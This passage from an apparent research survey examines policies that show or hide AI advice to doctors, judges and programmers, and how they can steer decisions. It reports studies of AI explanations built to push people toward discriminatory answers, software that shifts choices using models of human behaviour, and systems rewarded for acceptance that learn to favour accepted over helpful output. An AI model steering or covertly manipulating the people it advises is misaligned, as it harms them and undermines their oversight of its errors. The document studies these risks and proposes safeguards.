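These figures make the aggressive version look safer than it is. Programmers accepted 22.5 of every 100 suggestions, and the aggressive version hides 4.6 of those, or about a fifth. The cautious version hides about 6% of the accepted suggestions. Mozannar and colleagues also calculate that the aggressive version would raise the acceptance rate from 22.5% to 45.6%, which they expect to be an overestimate. The aggressive version shows 47.1 of every 100 suggestions, and programmers accepted 17.9 of those, or 38%.

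The records also lack much of what determines whether a programmer wants help. In a smaller study, 21 programmers labeled what they had been doing when each suggestion appeared, such as thinking about their code or reading documentation. With these labels, a model predicted acceptance correctly 84% of the time, compared with 62% without them.

A higher acceptance rate doesn't always mean that people work faster. A rejected suggestion may still give a programmer an idea, and rewarding a system for acceptance can make its suggestions worse. The first line of a solution is more likely to be right than the whole solution, so a system can raise its acceptance rate by offering less. To test this, the researchers took correct solutions to 164 programming problems, cut each one off at every possible point, and used a model trained on the Copilot records to pick the version that programmers were most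 likely to accept. When the model was given the problem description and at least one line of the solution, the version it picked ended within the first fifth of the remaining code for more than 60 problems. For at least 40, it was a single word or symbol. This bias toward short suggestions may arise partly because the model was trained only on suggestions that Copilot showed, which tended to be short.

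GitHub later added a minimal version of the method to Copilot and reported that similar filters raised acceptance. Mozannar and colleagues note that only a study with users could show whether hiding suggestions makes programmers more productive.

### Choosing between the AI, the radiologist and both

Records from randomized experiments can also test policies that sometimes leave the person out. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (Gao, Pang and colleagues, 2026) tests one on data from 159 radiologists and 324 chest X-rays. For each X-ray and each of two findings, the policy uses the AI's probability alone, a radiologist's estimate without AI, or a radiologist's estimate with AI. The original experiment randomly assigned X-rays to radiologists with and without AI, and every X-ray was read both ways.

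The policy uses a model that predicts the result of each choice. It subtracts the cost of a radiologist's time from the predicted scores of the two choices that involve a radiologist, then picks the choice with the highest score. A hospital can therefore change that cost without retraining the model. The accompanying theory gives a guarantee that requires the model's average predicted loss to be close to the actual average loss under each policy compared, though the model can still be wrong about individual cases. The guarantee also requires every choice to have some minimum chance of appearing in the records, and halving that chance quadruples the number of records required.

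The researchers trained the policy on 259 X-rays and tested it on the other 65. The score is 1 minus the gap between the estimated probability and the true answer, which is 0 or 1. The table shows the results with no penalty for using a radiologist's time.

| | Airspace opacity (cloudy areas in the lungs) | Cardiomediastinal abnormality (in the heart or central chest) |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 0.697 | 0.768 |
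| Radiologist with AI | 0.771 | 0.743 |
| Learned policy | 0.795 | 0.768 |

Always using a radiologist with AI was the best single choice on the training data. The learned policy beat it by an average of 0.025. In hindsight, a simpler rule would have achieved half of this gain (0.0125) without choosing separately for each X-ray: always use the AI alone for cardiomediastinal abnormality and a radiologist with AI for airspace opacity. The other half came from airspace opacity, where the policy withheld the AI's prediction from the radiologist on 39 of the 65 X-rays. That half is uncertain because there were so few test X-rays.

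The policy used less human time as the penalty for using it increased. At a penalty of 0.02 per reading, the policy gave all but one of the cardiomediastinal decisions to the AI, and at 0.10 or more it gave the AI every decision.

The economists who ran the original experiment had viewed assisted radiologists less favorably. Their abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023), concludes that unless radiologists' mistakes in using AI can be corrected, it is best to assign cases either to humans or to AI, but rarely to a human with AI help. Gao and colleagues found much the same when they included a small cost for human time. Without that cost, their policy chose an assisted radiologist for just over half of its decisions.

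### Predicting hidden advice from always-on records

Gao and colleagues needed readings both with and without AI. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) need only records in which the advice was always shown, but they make the strong assumption that a person's accuracy depends only on the probability that the advice conveys, whatever policy produced it. If so, a single curve V(x), the chance that people are right when the AI puts the probability at x, is enough to predict the effect of any policy.

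With help from OpenAI's GPT-4o, people in the researchers' experiment judged whether statements were true. To predict how they would perform without advice, the method treats them as if the AI had given each statement the average chance of being true. About 65% of the statements were true, so people without advice should perform as they do when the AI gives a 65% chance. The researchers used 45,030 judgments made with advice to predict the following results.

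| Policy | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|
| People decide without advice | 67.3% |
| People see one of three risk levels | 73.2% |
| AI decides everything | 73.3% |
| People always see the AI's probability | 73.5% |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest without advice | 74.8% |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest with advice | 75.1% |

They then tested the five policies that involve people on new participants. Every prediction was within 1.6 percentage points of the actual result, which is unusually good evidence that past decisions can predict the effect of an untried policy.

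The method also accounts for what people infer from the policy. If the AI handles the cases it is confident about, the remaining statements are harder, and only 57% of them are true instead of 65%. The prediction for the fifth policy therefore uses V(0.57). In Gao and colleagues' data, the radiologists' responses came from an experiment that randomly assigned who saw the AI's prediction, so the responses could not reflect any inference from a policy.

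The estimated curve was approximately convex, and in Chen and colleagues' theory, convexity rules out harm from advice. Withholding advice from the person deciding therefore could not improve accuracy in this task. People underused confident advice, but the remedy was to let the AI decide the cases where it was confident. Once it did, showing advice on the remaining cases added only 0.3 points.

Agarwal and colleagues also reused the curve to estimate the effect of replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol, without new participants. The best policy still gave people some of the statements, though far fewer, and did only negligibly better than the new model alone.

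Their assumption generally fails when people and the AI rely on the same evidence. In an extreme case, a doctor's own judgment always matches the AI's. If the AI's probability is 50%, the doctor does no better than a coin flip. If the doctor knows only that the AI's probability is either 0% or 100%, the average is still 50%, but the doctor's own judgment is enough to decide the case. For the statements, the overlap was small, with a correlation of 0.13 to 0.20 between people's assessments and the AI's after accounting for the true answer. A radiologist and a model that read the same film probably overlap more, so a hospital should not rely on this shortcut without a live test.

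### Changes that old records miss

Records can meet the first four of Giacchetta and colleagues' conditions and still fail the fifth, because withholding advice may mean something different once a policy controls it. A doctor can infer nothing about a film from a score hidden at random, but may take a score hidden by a policy as a sign that the film is easy or that the model is unsure. When Jabbour and colleagues told clinicians that a prediction was missing, the clinicians did not decide as they had without AI.

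In the example with 400 records, suppose doctors notice that the policy hides advice on easy films and start reading those films less carefully, so their accuracy on them falls from 88% to 81%. Overall accuracy under the policy is then 75.5%, which is below the 79% predicted from the records and slightly below the accuracy with always-on advice. More records of the same kind would make the wrong prediction look more certain.

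Users' behavior also changes. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) examines how radiologists used an AI tool for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, in ordinary clinical work. Their pattern of agreement with the tool shifted over time, and they still differed widely from one another after years of use. Records from a tool's first months may therefore reflect habits its users no longer have, and an average over many radiologists may describe few of them well.

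Suppose doctors learn to spot the model's mistakes on easy films, so that their accuracy with advice rises from 82% to 89%. Hiding the advice would then be slightly harmful, but a policy that never shows advice on easy films would produce no records of the change. If the hospital instead showed advice on a random 5% of 1,000 easy films a month, it would take about four months to collect the 200 or so films needed to detect the rise reliably.

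## Informing people or steering them

A hospital that has learned how its doctors decide with and without advice can use that knowledge for purposes other than accuracy. Any policy based on the value of showing displays a score when it predicts that the doctor will decide better after seeing it. The same system could instead display a score when it predicts that the doctor will then decide the way the hospital prefers. The worry is that such systems amount to *steering*, which means choosing what a person sees for its predicted effect on their decision rather than for what it tells them about the case.

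### One model, two objectives

Suppose one model advises doctors on whether to order a CT scan for a possible blood clot, and another predicts how often they will order the scan with and without that advice. The advising model rates type A patients as high-risk, but only 20% of them need the scan. Doctors see type B patients as high-risk, but only 10% of them need it. Assume for simplicity that, within each type, doctors order scans equally often for patients who need one and patients who don't.

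| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| AI's advice | Scan | No scan |
| Doctor orders a scan if the advice is hidden | 30% | 60% |
| Doctor orders a scan if the advice is shown | 70% | 20% |
| Wrong decisions if the advice is hidden | 38% | 58% |
| Wrong decisions if the advice is shown | 62% | 26% |
| Choice that minimizes errors | Hide | Show |
| Choice that maximizes scans | Show | Hide |

If the hospital earns money from each scan, it can use the same model of the doctors to set a policy that maximizes scans, which reverses every choice about when to show the advice. When the two types are equally common, doctors scan 45% of patients whether they always see the advice or never see it. They scan 25% under the policy that minimizes errors and 65% under the policy that maximizes scans, even though all the advice they see is the AI's real output.

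Noti and Chen's random forest predicts whether the person or the algorithm is more accurate, but does not predict how the person will respond to advice. Amin, Yin and Khanna's two-model system makes more use of predictions about people's responses. It sometimes shows people a copy of their own likely judgment so that they will keep trusting the AI, although this tells them almost nothing new about the case.

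### Explanations built to push people

Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, tested how much a model of people's behavior can be used to shift their decisions. Participants judged whether someone earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, whether a text was biased, or whether a text was toxic. For each case, they saw an AI's recommendation and an explanation that scored how much each fact or word had contributed to the recommendation.

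The researchers recorded how 272 people responded to 15 cases each. A model trained on these responses predicted decisions with 65% to 79% accuracy, depending on the task. They then used the model to generate new explanations meant to push people toward a chosen answer. The AI's recommendation stayed the same, and the new explanation still had to support it overall. About 1,190 people took part in the tests. Some saw these altered explanations, and others saw explanations from two standard methods, SHAP and LIME.

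In the harmful version, the chosen answers were discriminatory, such as that men earn more than $50,000 and women earn less, or that Black defendants reoffend and white defendants do not. In the helpful version, the chosen answer was a best guess that combined people's unaided judgments with the AI's.

| Task | Harmful version: difference in error rates between groups | Helpful version: accuracy |
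|---|---|---|
| Income | Larger for false positives (p < 0.05) | Significantly higher |
| Reoffending | Larger for false positives (p < 0.05) | Significantly higher |
| Biased text | Larger for false negatives (p < 0.01) | Significantly higher |
| Toxic text | Weak evidence of an increase for false positives (p < 0.1) | No significant change |

The harmful explanations made decisions significantly less fair in three of the four tasks, but on only one of the two measures in each. The helpful explanations made no difference on toxic texts, perhaps because people already judged those texts correctly more than 80% of the time.

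Participants rated their trust in the AI and qualities of the explanations such as usefulness and transparency. In most tasks, their ratings of altered and standard explanations did not differ significantly. Li and Yin conclude that people generally don't notice anything wrong. The ratings are a weak test of this, because each participant saw only one kind of explanation and the survey did not ask whether it seemed altered. Even so, users can't be relied on to report a problem.

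The altered explanations were also false in a way that selectively shown advice is not. The researchers produced them without access to the AI model, so the scores contained no information about how it reached its recommendation. Even the helpful explanations improved decisions by misinforming people about the AI. A policy that can only show or hide a genuine score has less power to steer people.

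### Pushing choices without false information

*Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020) showed in three games that a system can shift people's choices without making anything up. In the first, people repeatedly chose between two squares, and software decided in advance which choices would earn a reward. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, so neither was better overall. Using a model of earlier players' choices, the software placed one square's rewards on turns when players were likely to choose it, and the other's on turns when they were not. The 157 participants chose the favored square 70% of the time.

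In the second game, people had to press a key when they saw a common symbol and not press it when they saw a rare one. The software could change only the order of the symbols, and it did not react to individual players. People made an average of 11.7 errors in 350 trials when the software chose the order, compared with 9.5 when the order was random.

The third game resembles the CT example most closely. In each of ten rounds, a participant received 20 units of money and could invest some of it with the software. The experimenters tripled the investment, and the software determined how much to return. Using the same model of human players, the researchers trained one version to maximize its own earnings and another to equalize both sides' earnings. With real players, the first version earned significantly more, while the second produced a significantly smaller gap in earnings.

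The players in these simple games had no other way to find out where the rewards were, whereas a doctor can examine the patient. Dezfouli called the research theoretical but thought its implications could be "quite staggering", according to CSIRO (2021), the Australian science agency where he worked.

### How true information can steer a perfect reasoner

People who reason perfectly can also be steered. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the example of a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who wants to make the right decision. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses which investigation to run but must report the result honestly, and the judge knows how the investigation works.

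The prosecutor could get the same result with a policy that shows or hides advice. Suppose software identifies with certainty which 3 of 10 defendants are guilty and which 7 are innocent. The prosecutor sets it to report "innocent" for four of the innocent defendants and to show nothing for the other six defendants.

| What the judge sees | Guilty defendants | Innocent defendants | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
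| "Innocent" | 0 | 4 | Acquit |
| Nothing | 3 | 3 | Convict |

When the screen is blank, the chance of guilt is exactly 50%, so the judge has no reason to prefer either verdict. The example assumes a conviction. (Hiding the result for slightly fewer innocent defendants would raise that chance above 50% and give the judge a reason to convict.) The judge therefore convicts 6 of the 10 defendants, while knowing that only 3 of the 10 are guilty.

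Without the software, the judge would acquit everyone and be right about 7 of the 10. The software leaves that number unchanged, so the prosecutor gets the whole benefit. If the software showed every result, the judge would be right about all 10. Knowing the rule does not help the judge, because a blank screen is evidence of guilt.

An organization might use the same method for a purpose that many people would support. *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* (Xu, 2024) discusses a child protection service in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where an algorithm scores the risk in each report of maltreatment. Suppose a social worker investigates only if the risk is at least 60%, because investigations are laborious, while the agency wants an investigation at 40%. Half of the reports have a risk of 50%, and the rest have a risk of 80%. A worker who sees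 exact scores will skip the reports at 50%. If the software instead labels every report "elevated", the worker can judge each one only by the average risk of 65%, and so investigates them all.

Xu proves that the most informative algorithm can be the wrong choice for an organization whose staff have different priorities. In the same model, requiring a human to decide can lead to worse decisions than using the human alone or the algorithm alone. The agency can also make the decision itself, and leaving it to the worker is worthwhile only if the worker's private information could lead to either action and the agency would agree with the worker in both cases. An agency that openly overrules its workers loses what they know about the family, but it does not have to mislead them about the risk or withhold the details.

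### People who take the selection at face value

The judge in the prosecutor's example understood what a blank screen meant, but many people would not. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making* (Guo and Spiess, 2026) studies systems that choose a few facts about a case for a busy person to read, such as the main points of a job application. It compares two kinds of reader. A *sophisticated* reader considers why the system chose those facts, while a *naive* reader estimates the remaining facts as if the choice carried no information.

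A designer with other aims could easily mislead a naive reader with true facts. Suppose a judge's decision depends on two independent facts about each defendant, each of which is unfavorable half the time. The judge detains anyone who has at least a 40% chance of having two unfavorable facts. The software shows the judge only one fact, and it shows an unfavorable one whenever the defendant has one, as three-quarters of defendants do.

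A naive judge assumes that the hidden fact is unfavorable half the time, and detains all of these defendants. A sophisticated judge works out that only a third of them have two unfavorable facts, and detains nobody. If both facts were visible, the judge would detain a quarter of all defendants. The sophisticated judge is not misled by the selection, but still lacks the hidden fact.

Guo and Spiess mostly assume that the designer and the reader share the same goal. Even then, a policy can fail if it requires inferences the reader doesn't make. For example, suppose a patient has a minor test result of 0 or 1 and a major one of 0 or 9, with all four combinations equally likely, and the doctor can see only one result. The software shows the minor result if the two add up to an odd number, and the major one otherwise. A sophisticated doctor can use this rule to work out both results exactly. A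 naive doctor ignores the rule and, on seeing the minor result, guesses 4.5 for the major one. The naive doctor's average squared error is 10.25, compared with 0.25 if the software always showed the major result.

The paper favors policies designed for naive readers because they are easier to compute and a sophisticated reader does at least as well as a naive one under any policy. Sometimes the best policy for naive readers shows fewer facts than it could. In a simulation based on 1,521 homes around Minneapolis and St. Paul, a naive reader formed a more accurate overall picture of a home and its value from ten facts chosen for that home than from all 43 available facts.

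This result supports selecting information, but it also shows that selection can come close to steering. The software had the home's market value and chose facts that would bring the reader's estimates closer to it. A real advising system would have only a prediction, and if that prediction were wrong, choosing facts that led people to it would make the error look well supported.

### When selection becomes manipulation

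Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, call a system manipulative if it acts as though it were intentionally and covertly pursuing an incentive to change a person. By this definition, a system can be manipulative even if its designers did not intend it to be and nobody is harmed.

Under the definition, selection alone is not manipulation. It also matters why an adviser leaves something out and whether the person being advised knows, so the fact that every adviser selects is only a partial defense of advising policies. A radiologist who reports to a surgeon, for example, leaves out most of what is on the film. Leaving out a finding because it is irrelevant is different from leaving it out because it might lead the surgeon to cancel an operation that the radiologist favors.

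Another defense is that the system only tries to make people more accurate, which is what they want. Noti and Chen argue that their policy fits the decision maker's objective. A shared goal removes the conflict between the prosecutor and the judge but does not make covert methods acceptable. Li and Yin's helpful explanations would still count as manipulative under Carroll and colleagues' definition.

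The goal of accuracy can also hide a choice between kinds of error. Noti and Chen's learned policy produced fewer false alarms but more missed violations than always showing advice. It moved roughly 130 of every 1,000 defendants from a high-risk rating to a low-risk one. Judges might disagree about this shift even if they all said they wanted accurate predictions.

Defenders can also point out that always-on advice shifts decisions too. It can make people reluctant to go against a recommendation, and in Noti and Chen's experiment it led participants to imitate the algorithm even in their first estimates.

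Always-on advice is therefore not neutral. But under Carroll and colleagues' definition, having an effect on people is different from having an incentive to produce it. A system that shows all its advice cannot choose what to show based on how it will influence people, although it may do just as much damage as one that can.

The definition most strongly supports the objection that the selection is hidden. A doctor who doesn't know about the policy may take a blank space to mean that the AI found nothing. A hospital can answer this objection by telling its doctors about the policy.

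Openness does less to address the concern that people will stop checking the AI. Suppose a model is wrong about 100 of every 1,000 films, and doctors report half of the errors they see. If the advice is always shown, the hospital receives 50 reports. If a policy hides 80 of the wrong answers, the hospital receives only 10 and may be slow to notice when the model gets worse. Noti and Chen's design relies on software to catch errors, but then somebody has to check the software. Forcing doctors to choose from a set of answers weakens their role as a check even more.

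The definition also covers systems that nobody designed to steer people. A developer who only wants to save people time might reward a system when they accept its advice, though acceptance is a faulty measure of benefit. The system then has an incentive to show whatever advice people will accept, whether or not it helps them.

### Safeguards

Noti and Chen trained their risk score separately from the policy that decides when to show it, partly to make the score as accurate as possible and to keep training from biasing it to influence people. This separation guards against the kind of false output that Li and Yin created. TeamRules lacks this protection because it trains the advice and the policy together.

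Separation cannot prevent biased selection, though. The prosecutor's software never reported anything false, and the CT advice was genuine under both policies. A stricter rule would also bar the policy from using predictions of the person's response. This might reduce accuracy somewhat, because the system could no longer detect that a doctor tends to accept the model's wrong answers and reject its right ones.

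Disclosing the rule helps people who would otherwise take the selection at face value. In the example with two facts, disclosure could stop the judge from detaining three-quarters of defendants, if the judge understood what the rule implied. It would not help the judge in the prosecutor's example, who already knew the rule, but it would let defendants and lawmakers object to the rule.

The disclosure also has to include the objective. A notice that reads "advice appears when it is likely to change your decision for the better" would not help doctors in the CT example much unless the hospital also explained what it meant by "better". Noti and Chen acknowledge that their study does not address transparency beyond giving a high-level explanation of the algorithm.

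Letting people request hidden advice protects them more directly from an operator with different interests. If the judge could ask to see every hidden result, the prosecutor's plan would fail. But doctors who request hidden advice can also see misleading advice, so one compromise would be to show hidden advice only after the doctor's decision is final. The advice could no longer affect that decision, and doctors could still see what the policy had hidden and report the model's errors.

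A hospital can also audit whose decisions the policy changes, and in which direction, by comparing decisions made under the policy with those made when software shows advice at random. In the CT example, the profit-seeking policy would stand out because it raises the share of patients scanned from 45% to 65%. But an insurer that wanted as few scans as possible would hide the advice for type A and show it for type B, just as the policy that minimizes errors does. To tell these two apart, the hospital would have to include other patients in the audit, such as those who need a scan that their doctors would not order without advice. It would also need to find out who really had a clot.

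Audits should also compare results across groups of people. Noti and Chen calculated a combined measure of how much more participants' errors disadvantaged Black defendants than white ones. It was 0.094 without advice, 0.145 under the learned policy and 0.152 with always-on advice. The learned policy looks slightly fairer if compared only with always-on advice, but the disparity was smallest without advice.

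An outside auditor may have only records of what users did. In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues propose fitting a small model to each user's choices and flagging users whose behavior moves outside the normal range. Using choice and key-press tasks like those of Dezfouli and colleagues, they found that people's behavior before steering predicted how susceptible they would be to it (a correlation of −0.60). An auditor would need records of how people behave without steering, and would have to distinguish steering from ordinary learning. The same predictions could help an operator choose whom to target. Li and Yin, whose model needed only about 4,000 recorded decisions, stress the need to secure such data against misuse.

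### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers manipulation in Article 5 and human oversight in Article 14. Article 5 bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of distorting people's behavior. The ban applies if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. That decision must also cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or to others. The ban took effect on February 2, 2025.

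Article 5 is narrower than Carroll and colleagues' definition because it requires significant harm. It would probably not cover a policy that hides misleading advice and reduces errors. The policy that maximizes scans is closer to being covered, but a regulator would have to show that hiding genuine advice is a manipulative or deceptive technique and that the unnecessary scans are likely to cause significant harm.

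Article 14 covers high-risk systems, which include many AI systems used in courts and in medical devices. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand what the systems can and cannot do, stay aware of the tendency to rely on them too much, interpret their output correctly, and disregard or override it. These requirements were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026 for uses such as courts and from August 2, 2027 for products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

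Article 14 does not expressly require a system to show every output, and hiding misleading advice could serve the article's aim of reducing overreliance. But doctors cannot interpret or override a score they never see, and they will struggle to understand the system's limits if they do not know that it hides some advice.
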